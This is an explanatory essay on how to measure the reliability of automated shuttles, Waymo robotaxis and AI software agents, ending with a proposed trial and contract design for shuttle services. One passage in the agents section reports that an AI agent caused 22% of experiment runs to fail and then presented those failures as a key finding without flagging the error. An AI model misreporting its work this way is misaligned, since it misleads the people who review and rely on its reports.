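Waymo's record on city streets did not carry over to freeways. In April 2026 several of its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones. SFist (2026) reported that the company suspended freeway rides in May, a day after it halted all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars that had driven into flooded areas. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that the company then recalled all 3,871 cars with that generation of the software. According to the recall notice, the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone or gave priority to avoiding another hazard. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 incidents.

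Freeway rides resumed later in the year. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of Highway 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to the company's permit on 11 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited their repeated entry into construction zones (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The restriction applies to driverless testing as well as paid rides (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

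Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five American regions that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, so the attendant came back for that part of the operating domain. The DMV has set no date for lifting the restriction and first wants proof that the cars reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles.

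Waymo called the episodes largely isolated and noted that the Highway 101 incident caused no collision or injury. The incident would therefore not appear in any comparison of crash rates. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the 95% reduction does not show how the cars compare with human drivers there. A rate cannot be calculated from the 13 earlier incidents without the number of freeway miles driven.

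The three cars entering the same closure are a separate warning, because cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place. When a human driver misreads a closure, the next driver may read it correctly. The usual calculations of reliability from a clean record assume instead that failures occur independently.

Construction also ended the Treasure Island shuttle service, which had only one loop. Waymo was affected much less because it could stop using freeways and continue on thousands of other roads.

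### Why shuttles still carry staff

Some recent shuttle services are meant to be permanent, or at least to lead to permanent ones, but they still carry staff. In November 2025, the Finnish city of Tampere began regular paid service on an automated bus line that links a residential area to the tram network. Shawash (2026), in *Autonomous mobility in transition*, reports that the bus has a safety supervisor on board, with a move to remote oversight planned as the service matures.

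In June 2026 Atlanta launched a year-long pilot of Beep shuttles with four stops on a route of about a mile. WSB-TV's *New driverless shuttles hitting the Atlanta streets* (2026) reported that the vehicles would have no drivers, but also that an attendant is always on board to take over. By then, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles in the Atlanta area with nobody at the wheel. A resident could hear both services called "driverless" that month, although only Waymo had removed the person responsible for taking over.

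Exposure accounts for much of the difference. One shuttle would need about 210 years to cover the 1.6 million miles in the earlier calculation. Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, a rate that would cover the same distance in under three days.

Waymo also gathered far more evidence before it removed its operators. When Schwall and colleagues published their analysis in 2020, Waymo's cars had driven over 20 million miles since 2009, nearly all with a trained person at the wheel. The analysis covered 6.1 million supervised miles, driven in a single year on the roads around Phoenix where Waymo planned to run without operators. Jacksonville's vans drove 1% of that distance in automated mode in their first year. Waymo also removed operators gradually, and by early 2020, 5% to 10% of its 1,000 to 2,000 weekly rides in the Phoenix area had nobody at the wheel.

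In the 2020 data, Schwall and colleagues found eight events, some real and some simulated, in which an airbag deployed or would have deployed if the operator had not stepped in. That is 1.3 per million miles over about 6.2 million miles. Waymo's current human benchmark for Phoenix is 1.32 per million, and its driverless cars there have since averaged 0.30. The software of 2019 may therefore have been no safer than an average driver and then improved about fourfold. The true improvement could be much smaller or larger, because eight events are few, the simulations depend on assumptions about other drivers, and the benchmark covers a different set of roads. Still, the comparison is a reason to have kept operators in most of the cars at the time.

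The vehicles also differed. Waymo fitted its sensors and software to ordinary cars, first a Chrysler minivan and later a Jaguar, so an operator could sit in a normal driver's seat with a wheel and pedals rather than use a handheld controller as shuttle attendants did. Waymo's software changed lanes and turned across traffic on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, while many shuttles needed help with left turns.

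Robotaxi programmes also have more money than shuttle trials. Shawash estimates that a fully autonomous vehicle can cost several times as much as a €35,000 conventional car. At three times the price, the 3,871 cars in the June recall would have cost about €400 million. Many shuttle trials leased only one or two vehicles, and remapping a single loop on Treasure Island was too expensive. A company with thousands of cars can spread the cost of mapping a street over every car that uses it, but its cars can still fail to notice a change, as they did in the construction zones.

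### Judging robotaxis by shuttles

Because of these differences, people can underrate automated driving as easily as they can overrate it. An official who judged the technology by the Raleigh shuttle of February 2020 would have thought driverless taxis were far off, although a few were already carrying passengers in the suburbs of Phoenix.

A shuttle's failure is evidence about another vehicle only if the same cause affects both. Falling snow and roadworks cause trouble for many automated vehicles, so the shuttles' problems with them were a useful warning. The inability to pass a parked van, however, was a limit of particular shuttle models. North Carolina therefore had reason to turn to automated buses and vans, although Jacksonville's converted vans kept their attendants, as the shuttles had.

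Shawash argues that defined routes, staff on board and carefully chosen weather look like failures only to people who take "autonomous" to mean independent in all situations. That is a fair defence of the shuttles as engineering, but a transit agency still has to pay the attendant, however it defines the word.

### Running the same task many times

Software agents are programs that use a large language model to complete a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing files or changing a booking. Researchers can repeat an agent's task under identical conditions, which was rarely possible with trips in shuttle trials, so they can measure the gap between capability and reliability directly.

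In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated customer service tasks five times each. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the agents' tools fail at random 20% of the time.

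One of their measures separates consistency from average success. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a given task, then

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task's consistency score is 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. One always completes four of five tasks and always fails the fifth, so its consistency is 1. The other completes each task four times out of five, so its consistency is 0.36. An employer can give the task the first agent always fails to a person and leave the rest to the agent, but has to check everything the second agent does.

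The second agent also shows why a demonstration can mislead. Given five independent attempts at a task, it succeeds at least once 99.97% of the time but all five times only 33% of the time. The first percentage describes its capability, and the second is closer to its reliability.

Rabanser and colleagues found that the reliability of software agents improved only slightly over 24 months, while their accuracy rose substantially. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Agents coped well with broken tools but could fail when the researchers rephrased the instructions. The models' confidence came to match their average success rate more closely, but on the research tasks, newer models' confidence was no better than older models' at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

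The size of the overall improvement depends partly on how the researchers built their score. Agents get credit for taking similar steps on every run, so an agent that finds several good routes to the right answer scores lower. Resistance to broken tools was already near its maximum, so it had little room to improve. The researchers acknowledge that their choices are subjective and that two sets of tasks are a narrow sample. They also had to leave out 24 of the original 50 customer service tasks because earlier work had found errors in them, and a wrong answer key can make a correct agent look unreliable.

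### Task length at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of the tasks it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The 80% horizon is shorter, because agents succeed more often on shorter tasks. METR estimates both by fitting a curve to results on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

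A curve of this kind can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented agent with a horizon of two hours and β = 1. Its 80% horizon is a quarter as long, or 30 minutes, and its 99% horizon is one ninety-ninth as long, or about 73 seconds. A headline figure of two hours would then describe an agent that its owner could leave alone, at 99% reliability, only with tasks of about a minute.

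METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

That is compatible with the small gains that Rabanser and colleagues found, because the two measure different things. If the hypothetical agent's horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, a task it completes half the time today will take two doublings to reach 80% and between six and seven to reach 99%. Reliability on any given task therefore improves quickly, while the newest agent remains unreliable on the hardest tasks it can attempt. A buyer with a fixed job will benefit from that improvement, but one who always gives the newest agent the most ambitious work will keep running into failures.

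An agent with a 50% success rate overall may also perform consistently on many individual tasks. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who knows which tasks belong to which group can plan around many of the failures, as with a shuttle that fails at the same junction on every loop.

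These tests also have a ceiling, so they may underrate the strongest agents. In February, METR (2026) reported that its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated, and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. But the tasks are tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In other research, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole.

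### Ten steps at 95%

Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, and an error at any step ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. With p = 0.95 and ten steps,

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so an agent that is right 95% of the time at each step finishes only about 60% of its tasks. With 100 steps it finishes fewer than one in a hundred.

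Agents can also notice and correct their mistakes. Let d be the share of errors that the agent notices, and suppose that it gets one more attempt at each of those steps, with the same chance of success. The chance of getting through a step becomes

p + (1 − p) × d × p

This table shows the effect for p = 0.95.

| Share of errors the agent notices (d) | Success per step | Ten steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
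| 0% | 95.0% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 77% | 7% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 89% | 30% |
| 100% | 99.75% | 98% | 78% |

An agent that notices its errors finishes many more long tasks, even with the same basic skill at each step. Noticing an error doesn't help when nobody can undo the step, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. If one of the ten steps is irreversible, the agent can't finish more than 95% of its tasks, however well it recovers from errors in the other steps.

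The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy, with every step certain to succeed, and the other half have a 90% chance of success at each step. The average is still 95% per step, but the agent finishes 67% of its ten-step tasks instead of 60%, because the errors are concentrated in the hard half.

The shuttles were at the weak end of this table because the attendant did nearly all the recovery. Waymo's cars can do more of it themselves, but neither kind of vehicle can try again after driving into something it has not detected.

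### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, though the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models with similar benchmark results can therefore differ considerably in how much usable work they produce.

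The percentages are the share of marks the work earned, not the chance of success. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a task that scored 65% still failed, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. Similarly, the autonomy percentages in the shuttle trials did not show how many trips needed help.

There were no passes partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. It dropped a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, the remaining test will always show models falling short. This makes the models look worse than they are, whereas selective publication of shuttle reports probably made the vehicles look better than they were. Readers need the list of retired tasks as well as the scores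 on the current ones.

### Where the comparison with shuttles breaks down

A software agent that does well on tidy tasks is like a shuttle on a prepared route, and a person who checks its work is like the shuttle's attendant. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that completes 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable on its own.

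Agents, however, can be tested much faster than shuttles. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. In theory this takes about a day, though checking the results usually extends it to a week or two. No shuttle operator could gather as much evidence about a route in that time. But an agent with web access may find the answers to a published test online, a problem shuttle trials never had because a shuttle cannot look up where vans will be parked.

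Evidence about agents also goes out of date faster. Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.1 in October and its successor in November, and companies have since replaced several of the models that Rabanser and colleagues studied. By contrast, a transit agency that leased a shuttle for a year could reasonably expect it to behave much the same throughout, unless the maker changed the software.

The most important difference for the human backup is how much time they have. A shuttle attendant may have a second to act, whereas someone reviewing an agent's report can take an hour and reject it without harm, provided the agent has not already acted on it. But the reviewer still has to find the errors. In one of Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.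 Like the shuttle that drove over a traffic cone it had stopped detecting, the agent gave no sign that anything was wrong.

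## Trial designs that would measure deployed reliability

METR can run a thousand tests in a day, but a town with two shuttles gets perhaps 22 trips, each in slightly different weather and traffic. The trial's sponsor therefore has to decide before launch what those trips should prove and what will count as a failure.

### Stating the claim before launch

The Treasure Island trial came closer to this than most. Before service began, the Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency listed the figures it would collect every week and month. But five of the trial's six objectives began with the word "explore", such as exploring whether the technology could meet the island's needs, and almost any trial would meet such objectives. The numerical targets, for uptime and the interval between shuttles, could be met whether software or a person was driving.

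A trial can disprove a reliability claim only if the claim names the route, hours, conditions and success rate. For a loop like Treasure Island's, the claim might be that the shuttle will complete 99% of its scheduled trips on the 1.5-mile route without help from anyone on board, from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day, in any weather in which the city's buses are running. The sponsor would publish the claim with a short list of exclusions, such as a street that the police have closed to everyone, and every other lost trip would count as a failure. Using bus service as the weather standard prevents the operator and the shuttle's maker from deciding when the weather was too bad.

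To avoid a repeat of Jacksonville's "driverless" headlines, the same contract can require any announcement that calls the service driverless, autonomous or self-driving to say whether a trained person is on board to take over.

### Running on ordinary days

The simplest way to get a realistic mix of conditions is to run the full timetable for several months, as the Treasure Island agency planned to. A sponsor who can't afford that can pick days and hours from the timetable at random, before anyone has seen a weather forecast. If the operator then cancels service on a rainy day when the buses ran, every trip scheduled for that day counts as a failure.

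Roadside work needs a similar rule. The sponsor lists the mowing, trimming and snow clearing that the town would pay for in regular service, and crews do only that work. Having helpers clear the route ahead of the shuttle, as in the University of Utah's study of trust, would invalidate a study of reliability.

### Logging every kind of help

Treasure Island's attendants filled in a form for each disengagement, recording the time, place, weather, speed, cause and who started it. The form's listed fields did not include the loop number, although the ridership form did. Adding it would have made it possible to count the loops without a disengagement instead of estimating them from the total.

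The form also left out help that did not count as a disengagement. Attendants there took the shuttles through junctions with stop signs, as attendants in North Carolina did by pressing a button. A complete log would include those confirmations, along with gentle stops, system resets, stops made short of the marked place to avoid a known fault, and help with ramps and wheelchairs. Each scheduled trip would then fall into one of four groups: completed without onboard help, completed with it, started but not finished, or never run. Remote help would go in a separate column because it determines how many people the control room needs.

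An attendant watching the road can't write all this down. Most of it can come from the vehicle's record of button presses and a cabin camera, with trained staff reviewing the footage afterwards, as the Fairfax team did.

Reviewers will find that some takeovers were unnecessary, and replaying them in simulation can help to show which. The sponsor should publish the count both with and without these takeovers, because excluding them relies on the simulation's assumptions. California's new rules for test vehicles follow a similar principle. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the last draft before adoption, requires makers to report every system failure that a test driver handled, regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened otherwise.

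### A test of 299 trips

Suppose a shuttle completes each trip without onboard help with probability p. If trips are independent, the chance of n such trips in a row is pⁿ, as with an agent's steps. The sponsor needs enough trips that a shuttle with a rate of 99% or worse would rarely get through them all:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 299. If the shuttle completes 299 trips in a row unaided, the sponsor can say with 95% confidence that it completes at least 99% of trips unaided. On the example loop, where two shuttles make a combined 22 trips a day, that takes 14 days. At the same confidence level, demonstrating a 95% completion rate would take 59 consecutive unaided trips, and demonstrating 99.9% would take 2,995, or about four and a half months.

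The weakness of this test is that it fails many good shuttles. One that completes 99.5% of its trips unaided, and so is twice as good as the claim requires, has only a 22% chance of 299 clean trips in a row. A longer test that allows c failures is fairer. The number of trips it needs is the smallest n for which

Σ C(n, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05, adding up over k = 0 to c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trips fail. A shuttle with a true rate of exactly 99% has at most a 5% chance of passing any version in this table.

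| Failures allowed | Trips needed | Days at 22 trips a day | Chance that a 99.5% shuttle passes | Chance that a 99.9% shuttle passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 14 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 22 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 29 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 48 | 57% | 99.9% |

Before launch, the sponsor has to choose the trial length and how many failures to allow. If the sponsor instead starts with 299 trips and extends the trial to 473 after one failure, 628 after a second and 773 after a third, a shuttle that is 99% reliable has about an 11% chance of passing, compared with 5% if any one of those lengths is fixed in advance.

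Trips on the same day are also not independent, because they share the weather and the roadworks. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of trips by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trips in a day and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (no more alike than trips on different days) to 1 (identical). With 22 trips a day and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 3.1. The test that allows five failures grows from 1,049 trips to about 3,250 and takes five months. The number of failures allowed should rise in proportion, to about 15, and the exact pass mark should depend on the correlation measured in the trial.

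An overall pass doesn't show how reliable the shuttle is in rain. If 15% of trips are wet, a run of 299 contains about 45 wet ones, and even if all of them succeed, the shuttle could be failing on 6% of wet trips. To show 99% reliability on wet trips, the sponsor would need 299 of them without a failure, which would take about three months because only about three of the 22 daily trips would be wet.

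### Scoring Treasure Island by this test

If disengagements were spread randomly across runs, about one in six completed runs on Treasure Island had one. A shuttle with that record would almost certainly have failed the 299-trip test on its first day, even without counting help at stop signs.

Even with perfect software, the shuttles would have needed attendants to deploy their manual ramps. Attendants did so 18 times in 1,973 completed runs. If each was on a different run, then 0.9% of runs needed a person on board to deploy the ramp, and a shuttle with no other faults would have had about a 6% chance of 299 clean trips. A sponsor that wants driverless service therefore needs an automatic ramp and a way to secure wheelchairs without staff. Exempting wheelchair users' trips from the count would raise the score by leaving out the passengers who most need the service.

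Cancelled trips lower the score further. On the same assumption about disengagements, about 1,650 of the 2,537 planned runs, or 65%, finished without one. The sponsor should list trips lost to absent attendants separately, since a driverless service would not lose them, but should count trips lost to a damaged lidar in the score.

A shuttle trial's result is more informative when compared with that of an ordinary bus on the same route and timetable. Buses also miss trips because of roadworks and breakdowns, and a shuttle should not be penalized for a day when no vehicle could get through. If the bus operator also records whether each scheduled trip was completed, readers can compare the two services on the same days.

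### A separate argument for safety

Passing this test would provide very little evidence about collision risk. A test of 1,049 trips covers about 1,570 miles, and completing them without a collision rules out only rates above roughly one per 520 miles. Showing that the shuttle is safe requires other evidence, which engineers usually organise in a document called a safety case.

A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning. The templates separate the claims, the evidence, and the argument linking them. For the example loop, the broad claim might be that removing the attendant exposes people to no more risk than the ordinary bus. Narrower claims would cover whether the shuttle detects people on the road, whether it can stop without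 throwing passengers from their seats, and who will check the sensors each morning.

The method also makes engineers write down their doubts, which Bloomfield and colleagues call defeaters. Some are reasons to believe a claim is false, such as a record of the shuttle driving over a traffic cone it had stopped detecting. Others only weaken the support for the claim. For example, the evidence that a shuttle detects pedestrians might be 500 staged crossings in which every volunteer was an adult walking in daylight. For a shuttle that has always run with an attendant, the most important doubt is how many collisions the attendant prevented. Researchers have no settled way to turn such doubts into a number, so experts often have to judge whether the answers are good enough.

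Bloomfield and colleagues describe UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, as one of several standards that set goals and leave developers to show how they have met them. California now requires a safety case for a permit, and its DMV asks makers to cover, among other things, "functional safety" (what happens when a part fails), "safety of the intended function" (whether the design is adequate when every part works) and operational safety. Past shuttle incidents show why the distinction is useful. The Las Vegas shuttle worked as designed but could not avoid a reversing truck, which is a fault of the intended function. The miscalibrated lidar that sent a Treasure Island shuttle over a kerb was a fault in operations.

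According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department has not made any one standard compulsory because no single standard covers automated driving as a whole. Makers submit a description of how their evidence supports the safety case, not all the evidence. That keeps the paperwork manageable but leaves officials relying heavily on the maker's account, so a town can reasonably ask an independent engineer to read the full safety case. A sound safety case also does not show that the shuttle would work well as a bus, since a vehicle that stops for every drifting bag could have an excellent one.

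### Deciding when the attendant leaves

Jacksonville's transit authority planned to remove the attendants from its shuttles without publicly naming a figure that would determine whether to do so. A sponsor can set three conditions in advance.

The shuttle must first pass the trip test, and someone other than its maker must have reviewed the safety case. It must then pass a second trip test as a rehearsal for driverless service. The attendant stays on board but steps in only to prevent harm, and remote staff handle everything else. A shuttle that does well in the first test could fail the rehearsal if the remote staff can't restart it or lose their connection, and it is much better to find that out while the attendant is aboard.

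The sponsor also needs a rule for bringing the attendant back. At 22 trips a day, a shuttle that just meets the 99% claim would need someone to go out and help it between six and seven times a month. If failures occur at random, it would need 12 or more of these rescues in only about 4% of months, so 12 is a reasonable trigger. For incidents, the Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency's procedure is a good starting point. The agency recommends one to seven consecutive days of successful testing, depending on whether the automation behaved as expected and whether anything was damaged. Any injury suspends the trial. Seven days on the example loop come to 154 trips, enough to expose a fault that recurs on one trip in 50 but not a much rarer one.

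California requires a manufacturer to complete 10,000 automated miles with a driver before it can test a low-speed vehicle without one, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Other light vehicles need 50,000. On the example loop, 10,000 miles would take about 6,700 trips and ten months of full service, and it is more than three times the distance that the Treasure Island shuttles logged. Some shuttles may face the higher requirement because the draft rules define a low-speed vehicle as one with a top speed above 20 mph and no more than 25. Read literally, that definition excludes a shuttle that can reach only 15 mph.

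The mileage rule is unambiguous, but it sets no pass mark. The maker reports how the vehicle performed, and the department judges the result. A shuttle that needed help on every loop could still complete the 10,000 miles, though its maker would have to explain this to the department.

### What the official reports would show

Until 2026, companies testing in California had to report their disengagements every year. The California Assembly paper notes that this requirement ended once a vehicle had a deployment permit, so the state had no such figures for Waymo's commercial service. On 28 April 2026, the California DMV announced new rules that replace the disengagement reports with separate reports on miles driven, hard braking, test drivers' handling of system failures, and "immobilisations", meaning driverless vehicles stuck in a traffic lane. The draft made these reports due 120 days after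 the rules took effect, or about the end of August.

The department said it made the change because disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", since they mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies had asked for the new measure and complained about the burden of the old one, but the department's argument is still good, because the counts also depended on each driver's habits. The argument does not apply to reliability, however, because a routine takeover stops a passenger's trip just as a real failure does.

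When a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stranded at dark traffic lights in December 2025, the department depended on social media and the news for information about such incidents. Makers must now file an immobilisation report stating where a vehicle was stuck, for how long, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But the report covers only stops that end with someone collecting the vehicle or driving it, in person or remotely. If a remote assistant gives the software a new path after 15 minutes and the car drives itself away, the maker does not have to include the stop.

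California's new reporting rules would capture little of what happens in a shuttle trial. Suppose they had applied to the Fairfax trial, which logged 852 events. The hard-braking report applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, and the limit on the Fairfax route was 25 mph, so none of the trial's 148 emergency stops would appear. The report also requires a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second (6.7 mph), which is impossible for a shuttle travelling at 5 mph. The 189 manual detours would probably not appear either, because the shuttle wasn't designed to steer round parked cars, so needing a person to do it is not a malfunction. With an attendant on board, no stop could count as an immobilisation. The trial had no crashes, and its reports to the state might have contained little besides the miles driven.

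The braking rule probably reflects concern about other drivers hitting automated cars from behind, a type of collision that the Assembly paper describes as a disproportionate share of those cars' crashes. It was not written for standing passengers in slow shuttles. A city could get the missing figure cheaply by recording every stop above a set deceleration, whatever the speed limit.

Federal reporting rules cover only crashes. Companies must report a crash to NHTSA if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of it and someone was killed, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was hit, an airbag went off, a vehicle was towed, or someone was taken to the hospital. They must also report property damage, but since June 2025 only if it is at least $1,000, according to the trade association ASA. A 2026 Department of Transportation filing restates the reporting requirement, and California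 will keep collecting the same information if the federal government stops.

These reports omit trips that ended behind a parked van, and a passenger's fall in a shuttle that hit nothing, as happened in Columbus, may not qualify as a crash. Calculating a rate also requires the distance driven. California now collects that from companies every month, but *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes state rules as a patchwork, so a trial elsewhere may have to report much less.

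The state's new powers may be more useful to towns than its data. Before April, the department's only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now limit a fleet's size, operating hours, weather conditions or road types, or require a driver on board. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports one such restriction. A shuttle contract can include the same graded steps, so that a failure in heavy rain leads to limits on operating in rain rather than the end of the service.

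### Paying for delivered service

Since no regulator collects trip results for shuttles, the town has to get them through its contract. Treasure Island's agency paid Beep by milestones, which covered service levels, testing, training and data reports. The agency did not have to pay for a milestone until Beep had completed it satisfactorily, and Beep kept some freedom over how to run the service.

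The Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency still judged the contract too vague. Nobody had expected so many missed trips and repairs, and the agency and the operator spent a great deal of staff time negotiating over them. The agency advises others to specify how many vehicles the operator will dedicate to the service, how it will recover from a long breakdown, and what happens to its payment if it misses the targets.

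A finer-grained version would pay the operator for each scheduled trip it completes. The agency paid Beep $267,000, which works out to $135 per completed run or $105 per planned run. At a fixed $105 per completed run, it would have paid about $208,000. Operators would bear more of the risk, and some would raise their prices or decline to bid.

The contract must pay the operator the same amount for a completed trip even if an attendant drove some or all of it. If a takeover costs the operator money, attendants will feel pressure to delay taking over, and the log will be missing the events that matter most. The operator also needs a standby payment for trips it cancels on safety grounds, or it will have a reason to run in conditions the shuttle can't handle.

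California's test rules barred companies from taking payment for giving the public rides. The state allowed the Treasure Island service because the agency was reimbursing Beep's costs and the rides were free. A flat price per trip might look more like a fare, so a sponsor in California should ask the department before signing.

### Cost, refusal and gaming

At Treasure Island's cost per completed run, a five-month test of 3,250 trips would cost about $440,000, which small towns may not be able to afford. However, Treasure Island's original nine-month plan already included nearly 6,000 trips, so a sponsor with similar plans would mainly be paying for better records. The largest addition would be reviewing footage, which would take 142 hours for Fairfax's 852 events at an assumed ten minutes each. A town that can't manage even the shorter tests can still run a small trial, provided it does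 not claim 99% reliability.

Makers may refuse to share data, as one did with the researchers who studied attendants during the pandemic. Most of the protocol would still work, because a camera, a satellite tracker and the timetable are enough to classify every trip. Only the replays need the vehicle's software. The contract can count any takeover that cannot be replayed as necessary, which gives the maker a reason to cooperate. A single town has little bargaining power when only two or three firms make a suitable vehicle, but several towns using the same contract would have more.

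A maker could game any fixed test by tuning its software to one loop, or by sending staff ahead to move parked cars. Choosing the scored days at random and sending unannounced observers would make this harder. Software updates are harder to handle, because a count that spans three versions does not describe any one of them. The sponsor can allow a month or two for fixes, publishing the results without scoring them, and then restart the count whenever the maker changes the driving software. Some makers will hold back a useful improvement to protect a long clean run, so safety fixes must go in at once, even though they restart the count.

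Repeated trials also raise the chance of a pass. If five towns each test a shuttle whose true rate is 99%, there is a 23% chance that at least one will report a pass. Each sponsor should publicly register its trial before launch, stating the claim, the pass mark and a date for the results, and should report the results even if the service never opens. Such a register would have listed Toronto's shuttle as a trial with no passenger trips.

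Some developers will object, reasonably, that early trials exist to find faults. If a shuttle needs help on one trip in five, the problem will show up within a day or so, and a sponsor gains nothing by counting to 1,049. Engineers need to know why the shuttle failed, and they should be free to change the route and the software every week. These trials need the full log but no pass mark, and the sponsor should tell passengers that they are riding in a development test. The scored trial starts when someone wants to use the results to justify buying more vehicles or removing the attendant.
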